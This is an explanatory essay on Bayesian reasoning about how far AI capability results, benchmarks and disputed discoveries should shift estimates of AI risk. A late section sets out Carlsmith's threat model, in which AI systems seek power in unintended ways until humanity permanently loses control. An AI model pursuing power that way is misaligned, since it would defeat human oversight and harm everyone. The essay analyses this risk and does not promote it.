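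But there is an exception, which Carlsmith illustrates with an example he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river. You think there's an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and you know that if there isn't one, there will be a sign saying so at the one-mile mark. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is currently 8%. There's a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero, and an 80% chance that you won't see it and your estimate will rise to 10%.

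You can predict that you will become more worried about something even if you think it probably won't happen. The most likely path, with a probability of 72%, is that your estimate rises from 8% to 10% and then falls to zero.

Many people with moderate views about AI can expect capability results to raise their estimate of the risk. Someone may think that AGI is likely to arrive this century, that it carries a small risk of catastrophe, and that nothing will settle the question of danger until it is close. Each year in which progress doesn't stall then makes AGI more likely to arrive, which raises their estimate. They can expect these increases and still be right that AI will turn out fine.

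This argument justifies an increase only under two conditions. The first is that the passenger can't hear from upstream how big the waterfall is. If research on today's AI systems gives early clues about how dangerous later ones will be, a person who expects safety should also expect some reassuring clues. The second is that the predictable rise is small. In the river example, the estimate rose from 8% to 10%, a factor of 1.25, and the 80% chance of that rise is the most the $1/x$ limit allows. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% has either learned something else about the river or didn't believe their earlier estimates.

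### Learning from dramatic events

If expected results deserve small updates, perhaps big news stories do too. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a general version of this in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, an essay from January 2024. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before a dramatic event, a sensible person already has an estimate of how often such events happen, including the rare enormous ones.
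2. The event is one more observation to set beside that estimate.
3. One observation usually changes an estimate of frequency only slightly.
4. Policy should follow the estimate of frequency, so it should change only slightly as well.

His worked example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Under one theory, the chance of a pandemic caused by a lab leak is 33% per decade. Under another, it is 10%. If you find the two equally plausible, your overall estimate is about 21%. If you then learn that COVID was a lab leak, your probability for the first theory rises from 50% to about 76%, and your estimate for the next decade rises to 27.5%. If you learn that it wasn't, your estimate falls to 20%. Anyone who would restrict dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably do so at 20% too, so whether COVID came from a lab hardly matters for policy.

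Alexander thinks the same about the attacks of September 11, 2001. Someone who had studied the history of terrorism could have predicted an enormous attack every fifty years or so, prepared for it, and kept the same beliefs when one came. He also argues that if a community of 10,000 people probably includes 1,000 who have sexually harassed someone, a report about one of them should barely change your view of the community.

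The first premise describes what people should have done, but most haven't done it. A reader who never thought about how soon AI might prove a great theorem has no estimate for the proof to confirm. They need to form one now, and doing so may well change their view a lot.

The third premise depends on which theories the person took seriously. Someone might instead have been split equally between the 33% theory and a theory that lab leaks practically never cause pandemics, with a chance of 0.1% per decade. A confirmed leak would then almost eliminate the second theory and double the person's overall estimate, from 17% to 33%. A single observation can have this effect when it was nearly impossible under a theory the person took seriously.

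This premise is also weaker for capability results than for attacks or pandemics. The process that produced a terrorist attack may continue as before, but an AI system that has proved one hard theorem can start on the next the same day, in thousands of copies. Alexander makes an exception for cases like this, where people learn how something works instead of sampling how often it happens. He writes that if your spouse cheats at the first opportunity, you should make a big update about the next opportunity. He also makes exceptions for events that expose a flaw in your model of the world or that you had considered nearly impossible.

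The formula for the size of an update covers most of these exceptions. An update is large only if the person thought the result unlikely and their estimate depends heavily on whether it happens. A dramatic result may meet neither condition. For example, an AI system's win in a contest that everybody expected it to win can get heavy news coverage and justify no change in the estimate. A dull technical report may justify a large change if it contradicts a confident forecast.

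Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Telling people to react less to everything would therefore be too simple. Alexander's advice corrects the first error but could make the second worse.

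A dramatic event can also justify a large response without a large update. Hollywood insiders already knew about the abuse in their industry. According to Alexander, the allegations against Harvey Weinstein mattered because everyone now knew that everyone else knew, which let people act together. The Riemann proof might have a similar effect on legislators who had been worried for years, giving them a good reason to act now even though they would have no reason to raise their estimates of the risk.

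### Can a known result still teach anything?

If only the unexpected part of a result counts, a result that everybody already knows should not count at all. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, Glymour (1980) presented this problem of old evidence as a serious flaw in the Bayesian approach.

His best-known example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1915 Einstein argued for the theory by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's physics predicts. Astronomers had known about this for more than half a century, and physicists still found the argument extremely powerful. But if the evidence is already certain, then $P(E) = 1$ and $P(E \mid H) = 1$, and Bayes' rule gives

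$$P(H \mid E) = P(H) \times \frac{1}{1} = P(H)$$

Observing a result $E$ that was already certain changes no estimates, and observing one that was nearly certain can raise a theory's probability only slightly. For example, if $P(E)$ was 99% and a theory implies $E$, observing $E$ raises a 10% credence in the theory to only 10.1%.

One reply is to ask how probable the evidence would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. That works for a coin toss, because everyone can say what the chances were beforehand. Glymour doubts that it works for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because people became confident in the anomaly gradually. Urbain Le Verrier calculated it in the mid-nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890, and Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's value by a different method in 1912. No single earlier credence is clearly the right one to use.

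Garber gives a different answer in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. He points out that Einstein became more confident in his theory because he discovered that it implied the known facts about Mercury. The standard theory of credences can't account for such a discovery, because it assumes that people already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Real people don't, and Garber thinks that not knowing the first prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds. Once we allow people to be uncertain about logic, working out a logical consequence can change a credence just as an observation can.

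He also says that old evidence shouldn't increase someone's confidence in a theory if they built the theory specifically to explain that evidence and knew from the start that it would. They already counted the evidence when they first decided how plausible the theory was.

Philosophers still disagree about the details. Howson argues that Garber's approach and its successors can't solve the problem of old evidence, and that ordinary Bayesian methods already can. But both sides accept that old evidence can support a theory, and Garber's account fits the position of someone reading about AI fairly well.

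Suppose a reader has known for a year that AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies, but has never asked what this implies. They put the risk of a catastrophe at 10%, and they think there's a 30% chance that a sound argument leads from this fact to much faster AI progress and greater danger. They would raise their estimate to 24% if they found such an argument, and lower it to 4% if they looked carefully and found none. Weighted by probability, these average to their current estimate, since 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. If the reader works through the argument and finds it sound, they should raise their estimate to 24%, even though no laboratory has announced a new result.

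This reader should credit the increase to the argument, and shouldn't count the same fact about coding again if next month's news repeats it. Conservation of expected evidence applies to thinking as well as to news. If they were already sure that an afternoon's thought would leave them more worried, they should have been more worried before they started.

### Results that fail to arrive

If a result would have raised a reader's estimate, its absence must lower that estimate, and by more the more strongly the reader expected the result by now. The largest missing result in AI is AGI, and Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculated how much its absence at the end of 2020 should change forecasts of its arrival. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He starts by treating each year since 1956,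 when the field is usually said to have begun, as one attempt to build AGI with an unknown chance of success.

If the estimated chance of success in the first year was $1/N$, then after $n$ failed years the estimated chance for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Here $v$ represents how firmly the person held their starting estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a starting chance of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures if $v$ is 1, but only to 1/110 if $v$ is 10.

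A classic rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace sets the first-year chance at 1/2, and 64 failures then bring it down to 1/66. Davidson considers 1/2 absurdly high for an ambitious research project. After looking at how long other difficult technologies took, he prefers something between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. His formula, with $v$ at 1, gives these chances of AGI within 16 years:

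| Chance of success in the first year | Within 16 years, as seen at the start | Within 16 years, after 64 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure to build AGI should greatly change the forecast of someone who had expected it almost immediately, but hardly change the forecast of someone who had expected it to take centuries. Davidson therefore concluded that this failure was not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036. He put that chance at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, after counting attempts by research effort and computing power as well as by years.

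Davidson's method deliberately ignores how close AI already is to the goal. He lists this as a weakness and says that for some people, evidence about AI's current progress matters most. The capability results of 2025 and 2026 are the kind of evidence he left out, so his 8% is a starting point for someone who knows none of them.

The same reasoning applies to catastrophe. If someone thinks there's a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years, spread evenly, then after five quiet years their estimate for the remaining five should be about 5.3%. The estimate falls mostly because less time is left. The quiet years are weak evidence about the danger per year, and weaker still if the person expected danger only from much stronger systems.

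### Testing whether someone changes their mind too much

All these rules concern what a person expects in advance, which outsiders rarely know. But outsiders can test a sequence of published estimates without judging the evidence behind them. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure how much a person's credence moves and compare that with how much more certain the person becomes.

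Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty at credence $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence. Over one step from credence $p_1$ to $p_2$, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is $(2p_1 - 1)(p_1 - p_2)$. This averages to zero because $p_2$ must average to $p_1$.

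For example, you might want to know whether two fair coins will both land heads. You start at 25%, with an uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, you drop to zero and stay there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, you go to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

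Suppose a commentator's p(doom) starts at 20% and keeps switching between 20% and 40% as the news changes. The starting uncertainty is 0.16, and each switch adds 0.04 to the movement. After four switches, the total movement is 0.16, which is all the commentator should have expected over a lifetime, but they are back at 20% and no more certain than before.

That alone isn't proof of a mistake, because some people will see unusually contradictory evidence. Augenblick and Rabin derive a cautious cutoff for total movement, which a rational person would exceed at most 5% of the time. It is 2.69 for a starting credence of 50% and 1.64 for 10%. Their formula gives about 2.18 for 20%, so the commentator would have to switch 55 times to exceed it. The $1/x$ limit is much stricter if someone specifies this particular pattern in advance. A rise from 20% to 40% has at most a 1/2 chance, and a fall back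 to 20% has at most a 3/4 chance, because the credence in survival goes from 60% to 80%. Four round trips then have at most a 2% chance.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Both overreacting to new evidence and forgetting earlier information produce excessive movement. In the prices of a large sports betting market, by contrast, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal.

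The test can't detect every error. It is very hard to show from one sequence of estimates that someone changes their estimate too little, since a rational person may also drift toward certainty in tiny steps. The test also doesn't apply to forecasts of a date. Someone whose expected year for AGI goes from 2035 to 2050 and back may be rational, because a small chance of a very distant date can shift the average by decades.

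The swings in risk estimates may have a more charitable explanation. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to keep only some of the relevant considerations in mind at once, so their estimate on a given day depends on which ones they are thinking about. If so, the commentator who alternates between 20% and 40% isn't learning anything on most of those days, and the average of their recent estimates is probably a better guide to what they believe than the latest one.

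## From a reported score to general ability

A reader who raises their risk estimate because an AI system proved a theorem is usually making several inferences in a row. Someone reported the result, so the system probably has the skill. If it has the skill, AI is probably getting better at intellectual work in general. If AI is getting better in general, transformative AI is probably closer. The evidence can weaken at every step, and sometimes the result is no evidence at all that transformative AI is closer.

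### When support doesn't pass along a chain

A can be evidence for B, and B evidence for C, without A being evidence for C. Roche gives an example with playing cards in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*. If you learn that a randomly drawn card is a heart, you can be sure that it's red. If you learn only that it's red, the chance that it's a diamond rises from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it's a heart rules out its being a diamond. Roche and Shogenji give another example in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*. Being an academic philosopher makes it more likely that someone has a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes it more likely that someone is well paid, but being an academic philosopher doesn't make it more likely that someone is well paid.

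Suppose a company reports that its model got top marks on a hard mathematics test, after staff spent a year buying similar problems and training the model on them. The report is evidence that the model is good at mathematics, which is itself evidence of general ability, because models that do well at mathematics usually do well at other things. But the report may be no evidence of general ability, since the special training explains the score.

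Support does pass along a chain if the middle link screens off the two ends. This means that once someone knows whether the middle link is true, the original evidence tells them nothing further about the hypothesis. With $E$ for the evidence, $G$ for the middle link and $H$ for the hypothesis, the condition is

$$P(H \mid E \text{ and } G) = P(H \mid G) \quad \text{and} \quad P(H \mid E \text{ and not } G) = P(H \mid \text{not } G)$$

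Tomoji Shogenji proved in 2003 that this is enough. The credence in $H$ is an average of $P(H \mid G)$ and $P(H \mid \text{not } G)$, weighted by how probable $G$ is. If screening off holds, learning $E$ changes only the weights. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

$$P(H \mid E) - P(H) = \big[P(G \mid E) - P(G)\big] \times \big[P(H \mid G) - P(H \mid \text{not } G)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the evidence raises the probability of the middle link, and the second is how much difference the middle link makes to the probability of the hypothesis. If both are positive, $E$ supports $H$. The card example doesn't meet the condition, because someone who already knows that the card is red still learns something important from hearing that it's a heart.

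Shogenji thought the condition usually holds for testimony. If you know whether an event happened, it no longer matters that somebody said it did. He noted exceptions, such as the Dalai Lama telling you in Hindi that he lives in India. Living in India is some evidence that a person speaks Hindi, but the way he said it is much better evidence. Roche showed that such cases are harmless. Support still gets through if the evidence has an extra effect on the hypothesis, as long as that effect is never negative. (It sometimes gets through even when this weaker condition fails, but then there is no shortcut and someone has to work out the probabilities.)

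It is therefore useful to ask whether, supposing the skill is real, anything else in the report makes general ability less likely. A year of training on near-copies of the test would make it less likely, and a long list of hints from a human expert might too. A published proof full of original ideas from several fields would make it more likely.

A result can support a conclusion through a chain of likely steps without making the conclusion likely. Roche and Shogenji prove that when screening off holds, an increase in probability carries along a chain, but a probability above a fixed threshold may not. Suppose a result makes general progress 80% likely, and general progress would make transformative AI by 2035 60% likely. If transformative AI by then is impossible without general progress, its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, which is below one half even though each step was more likely than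 not.

### How much the evidence weakens

This example of chained inference uses invented numbers to test the hypothesis that transformative AI will arrive by 2035. A reader thinks a certain result was 80% likely if there is general progress, meaning that AI is improving fast at nearly all intellectual work, and 20% likely if there isn't, a ratio of 4. They also think general progress is 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 50% likely if it's false, a ratio of 1.8.

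The result could have come about with or without general progress, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for transformative AI by 2035 is therefore 0.74/0.50, or about 1.5, which is less than 1.8 and much less than 4.

A reader who started at 20% for transformative AI by 2035 would move only to 27%, while their credence in general progress would rise from 58% to 85%, about four times as many percentage points.

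More impressive results don't help much. If $L$ is the result's ratio for general progress, and $p$ and $q$ are the chances of general progress if the hypothesis is true and if it's false, the ratio for the whole chain is

$$\frac{1 + p(L-1)}{1 + q(L-1)}$$

With $p$ at 0.9 and $q$ at 0.5, this gives:

| Ratio of the result for general progress | Ratio for transformative AI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.27 |
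| 4 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.78 |
| Infinite (the result proves general progress) | 1.80 |

**If each link screens off the ones before it, a chain is never stronger than its weakest link.** When the evidence supports $G$ and $G$ supports $H$, the formula can't exceed $L$, because its numerator is at most $L$ and its denominator is at least 1. It also can't exceed $p/q$, because it rises toward that value as $L$ grows. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, reached the same conclusion about evidence in court and found that it holds wherever the weak link is in the chain.

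A chain can also be far weaker than its weakest link, especially if the middle link is rare. Suppose the chance of general progress is 2% if the hypothesis is true and 0.2% if it's false, a ratio of 10, and the result is still four times as likely with general progress as without it. The ratio for the whole chain is only 1.06/1.006, or about 1.05. It is this low because general progress is rare whether or not the hypothesis is true, while the result appears 20% of the time without general progress, so most appearances of the result are false alarms.

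The calculation so far assumes that the AI system achieved the result, but readers usually know only that someone said it did. Schum and Martin insist on separating testimony about an event from the event itself, and blame many earlier mistakes on confusing the two. Suppose a report like this would appear 95% of the time if the achievement is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Accounting for this uncertainty reduces the ratio for general progress from 4 to 2.3, and the ratio for transformative AI by 2035 from 1.48 to 1.31.

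There is some evidence that breaking a rough judgment into steps like these helps. Schum and Martin had twenty students assess the evidence in twelve invented criminal cases. When the students weighed large bodies of evidence in their heads, they made errors such as counting the same testimony twice or treating contradictory witnesses as if they agreed. They didn't make these errors when they judged the individual steps. The study was small, and it could only test whether people were consistent, since nobody knows the correct weight of evidence in an invented case.

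### Is the reported skill real?

How strongly a reported score supports a claim of general ability depends on how likely such a report would be if the system has the skill and how likely it would be if it doesn't. The second probability usually matters more. If the first is 95% and the second is 20%, the ratio of the first to the second is 4.75. Lowering the first to 70% still leaves a ratio of 3.5, while lowering the second to 2% would raise it to almost 50. Critics of capability results mostly argue that the second probability is higher than it looks.

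A reported score may overstate a model's general ability because of contamination. If the test questions or their answers were in the training data, the model may have memorized them. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for this by commissioning about a thousand new problems in the style of a popular test. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the most advanced models did nearly as well as before. So contamination can inflate a score even when the model has the skill being tested, and the way to find out is to test it on new questions.

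A model can't memorize an answer that doesn't exist yet, so a discovery seems to be safer evidence of general ability than a test score. But some people may already know an answer that is new to the public, as a dispute in September 2026 showed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced that Claude, with "only high-level direction from our scientists", had found something resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

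*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search in which copies of Claude surveyed reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. The researchers chose these enzymes as a test case. One of the top candidates was a family of enzymes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. According to the researchers, the session transcripts show that Claude read the DNA directly and recognized that the repeats were unusual.

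The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre then objected. His team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude, and the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre had studied the enzyme system for four years and suspected that Claude had benefited from that work, Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026). But he did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, CNN reported in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them.

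The dispute is about whether Claude can make such discoveries without help, not whether the enzyme system exists. The system's existence is more certain than before if two groups found it. Suppose a reader thought Anthropic's report was 90% likely if Claude can do this and 10% likely if it can't, a ratio of 9. After hearing Mestre's account, they think hints or leaked findings could easily have produced the same report, so they raise the 10% to 30%, and the ratio falls to 3. If they had started out thinking it 50% likely that Claude can do this, they should now think it 75% likely instead of 90%. They can make this correction without deciding who is right.

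If people had steered Claude toward the repeats, the instructions in the transcripts should show it. Leaked knowledge is harder to rule out from the transcripts, because a model that had absorbed the Copenhagen findings might also appear to notice the repeats for itself. Yoon and colleagues traced the behavior to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which is some evidence that the model noticed the repeats rather than remembered them.

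Selective reporting can weaken a result even when the announcement is true. Suppose a company tries its model on 20 open problems. A highly capable model would have a 30% chance of solving each one, and a less capable model would have a 5% chance. If the company had named one problem in advance and the model solved it, the likelihood ratio would be 6. But if the company tries all 20 and announces whatever works, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% for the highly capable model and 64% for the less capable one, so the announced success has a ratio of only about 1.6. Publishing the number of attempts and successes would restore most of the lost evidence.

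Companies do make many attempts. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard deviations above their average by luck alone.

Schum and Martin's work on witnesses suggests two partial remedies. Testimony against a witness's interest deserves extra weight, so a company's report that its model failed, or that people had to help it, should count for more than its report of a success. Missing testimony can also be as informative as testimony that is given. Google released Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which it led the field. When a table like this omits a well-known test, the model may have done badly on it.

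Finally, a test may not measure what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Many lacked a clear definition of the ability they were meant to measure, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. So a high score on a "reasoning" test is good evidence that the model does well on those questions, but weaker evidence that it reasons well. A model may also answer written questions about virology without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory, and researchers later examined this gap in a trial with novices. And a test can run out of hard questions, which is why the evaluation group METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide margin of error.

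### How far abilities rise together

If a score reflects real skill, it is also evidence of other abilities, because tests of quite different things tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation between two tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a coding score is nearly as good a guide to mathematics as to other coding tests.

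Another way to study this is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and the weights were fairly similar. Psychologists have found something comparable in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In humans, the main factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

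Correlations between AI models' scores on different tests partly reflect when the models were released, since a model from 2026 beats a model from 2023 at almost anything. Similarly, taller children in a school know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds, height is a poor guide to vocabulary. Epoch AI acknowledges that tests covering several years of models will show higher correlations because newer models are generally better, even where current models differ. A reader of today's news already knows the model's release date and wants to know whether a model that is surprisingly good at mathematics for its date will also be surprisingly good at other things. The published correlations are probably too high for that purpose.

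The number of factors also depends on which tests and models the researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that one study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) while another found only one. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests varied enough to cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done this for AI. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more consistent than they are.

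A single benchmark is a rougher guide to general ability than many combined. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score and related it to the length of tasks that models could complete. A single benchmark typically explained 62% of the variation in task length, less than the combined score did. Some single benchmarks did better, but that was probably luck, since there were at most 13 models to compare.

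After removing general capability, Epoch AI found a second pattern in the data, which combined strength at agentic tasks (working through many steps with software tools) with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best were all Anthropic's. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it matched what people believed about Anthropic's priorities.

The weakness at mathematics didn't last. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude produced their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have decided to work on mathematics, or Claude may have become better at everything, including mathematics.

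Epoch AI describes two worlds that correspond to these explanations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for each improvement. The correlations would look much the same in both worlds, so they are hardly any evidence for one over the other.

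For a single result the difference is large. Suppose a model does remarkably well at advanced mathematics, which was 80% likely if AI is making general progress. In the deep world this would be very unlikely without general progress, say 10%. In the contingent world a determined developer could have produced it anyway, so say 60%. The ratio for general progress is 8 in the deep world and 1.3 in the contingent world. A reader who finds the two worlds equally likely, with or without general progress, should use 0.8/0.35, or about 2.3. (Averaging the two ratios would give 4.7, which is much too high.)

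Epoch AI took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thought the heavy spending on specialized training data might be stronger evidence. The best test would be an unusual task that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what models saw in training. The famous examples aren't a fair sample, because people pay more attention to tests on which the leading models do badly. General progress can also continue in the contingent world, as long as developers have enough money to keep paying for every part of it.

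### The first-step fallacy

Long before language models, critics of AI had a name for careless reasoning from a particular result to general ability: the first-step fallacy. It is the assumption that AI research is moving along a continuous path toward human-level intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress toward that goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early researcher on machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

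The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the same criticism in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). People had described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence. Mitchell thought they were treating narrow and general intelligence as points on one scale. Researchers trying to move along that scale kept running into the problem of giving machines common sense.

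The monkey would have climbed the tree whether or not a moon landing was near, so the climb has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Similarly, Deep Blue won largely by examining around 200 million chess positions per second, which a machine could do however far away general intelligence was. The critics are right that a result can be a step in the right direction without being strong evidence that the goal is close.

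But they haven't shown that every first step has a ratio near 1. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and 16 years later an aircraft crossed the Atlantic nonstop. The first flight was good evidence because the same basic method, with better engines and wings, could go much further. Among Mitchell's own examples, neither Deep Blue nor Watson led to general systems, but GPT-3 did. Its successors use much the same basic approach and can now write software and prove theorems. Three cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but enough to show that "people said this about Deep Blue too" is a weak argument by itself.

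The argument about common sense has also become harder to make. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test using sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The test-taker has to say what is too big, which seems to require knowing something about trophies and suitcases. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90% right. Many researchers concluded that passing the test without common sense was easier than they had expected.

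That may be true, but a critic who counted failure on the test as evidence that machines lack common sense has to count success as some evidence that they have it. The critic can consistently discount the success for a specific reason, such as developers having trained models on this kind of sentence, but not just because a machine passed.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Almost nobody doubted the system's skill, so people argued instead about what such a skill implies.

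Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI system might improve very rapidly and overtake the rest of the world, a scenario people came to call "FOOM". Hanson expected progress to come from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, built up across the economy.

Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. It had discarded thousands of years of human knowledge of go and played better without it. It was simple, and a single laboratory had built it without needing components from across the market. Its ability had also grown very fast without it redesigning itself, the mechanism that most of his original argument relied on.

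Hanson accepted all the facts about go but thought they were weak evidence about general intelligence. Computer science already had simple tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. He argued that people should look at broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, to learn how complex such a system has to be. He thought a simple system for one game was likely whether or not general intelligence is simple, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

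Later systems gave each of them some support. Within two months DeepMind had used nearly the same method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi, so the method was not limited to go. But DeepMind had to train a separate system for each game, and Epoch AI uses the original AlphaGo as its example of the contingent world because it could only play go. Even at go, AlphaGo's successors had weaknesses. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a strategy that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading go program trained in a similar way. Human experts could learn the strategy and win without a computer.

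The broadly capable systems came from language models, and their success is mostly evidence against Hanson's view of complexity. One fairly simple method, predicting the next word of ordinary text, beat specialized programs at a wide range of language tasks. Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, as nearly worthless. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that looks back at the debate, says he was obviously right, since modern systems take nothing from Cyc and far surpass it.

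But language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so AlphaGo Zero was a poor guide to whether AI could do without accumulated human knowledge. Also, no single laboratory is far ahead of the others, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier.

AlphaGo Zero's method eventually proved useful outside games. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with the same kind of self-taught search, and solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by producing proofs that a computer could check. In both go and formal proof, a system can get a definite answer about whether it has succeeded, which is not true of most work. In 2017 a reader could reasonably have concluded from AlphaGo Zero that AI would become very good at tasks like these. Concluding something about AI in general required evidence from broader systems, as Hanson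 had said, although that evidence later supported Yudkowsky's view on simplicity.

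## From general ability to catastrophe

Someone convinced that AI is getting better at nearly everything has learned something about when transformative AI may arrive. The risk also depends on what happens if it does. Take a catastrophe that only transformative AI could cause, and let $T$ be the arrival of transformative AI by some date and $C$ the catastrophe by the same date. Then

$$P(C) = P(T) \times P(C \mid T)$$

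Suppose a result raises the first factor and leaves the second alone. The first factor can't go above 1, so the risk can't go above $P(C \mid T)$, which is the old risk divided by $P(T)$. **A result that only makes transformative AI more likely can multiply the risk by at most $1/P(T)$.**

The risk could at most rise tenfold for someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance, double for someone at 50%, and rise by a ninth for someone at 90%. These limits are lower if weaker AI could also cause the catastrophe, because part of the current risk then doesn't depend on $T$.

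### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, published an estimate that shows how this works. He was concerned with AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He divided the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

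1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage, over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
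6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The product of the first three is about 21%. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which implies a combined probability of roughly 25% for the last three.

If the later probabilities stay fixed, his estimate would respond to new evidence like this:

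| What the evidence makes certain | Risk by 2070 | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 1 |
| Premise 1 | 7.7% | 1.5 |
| Premises 1 and 2 | 9.6% | 1.9 |
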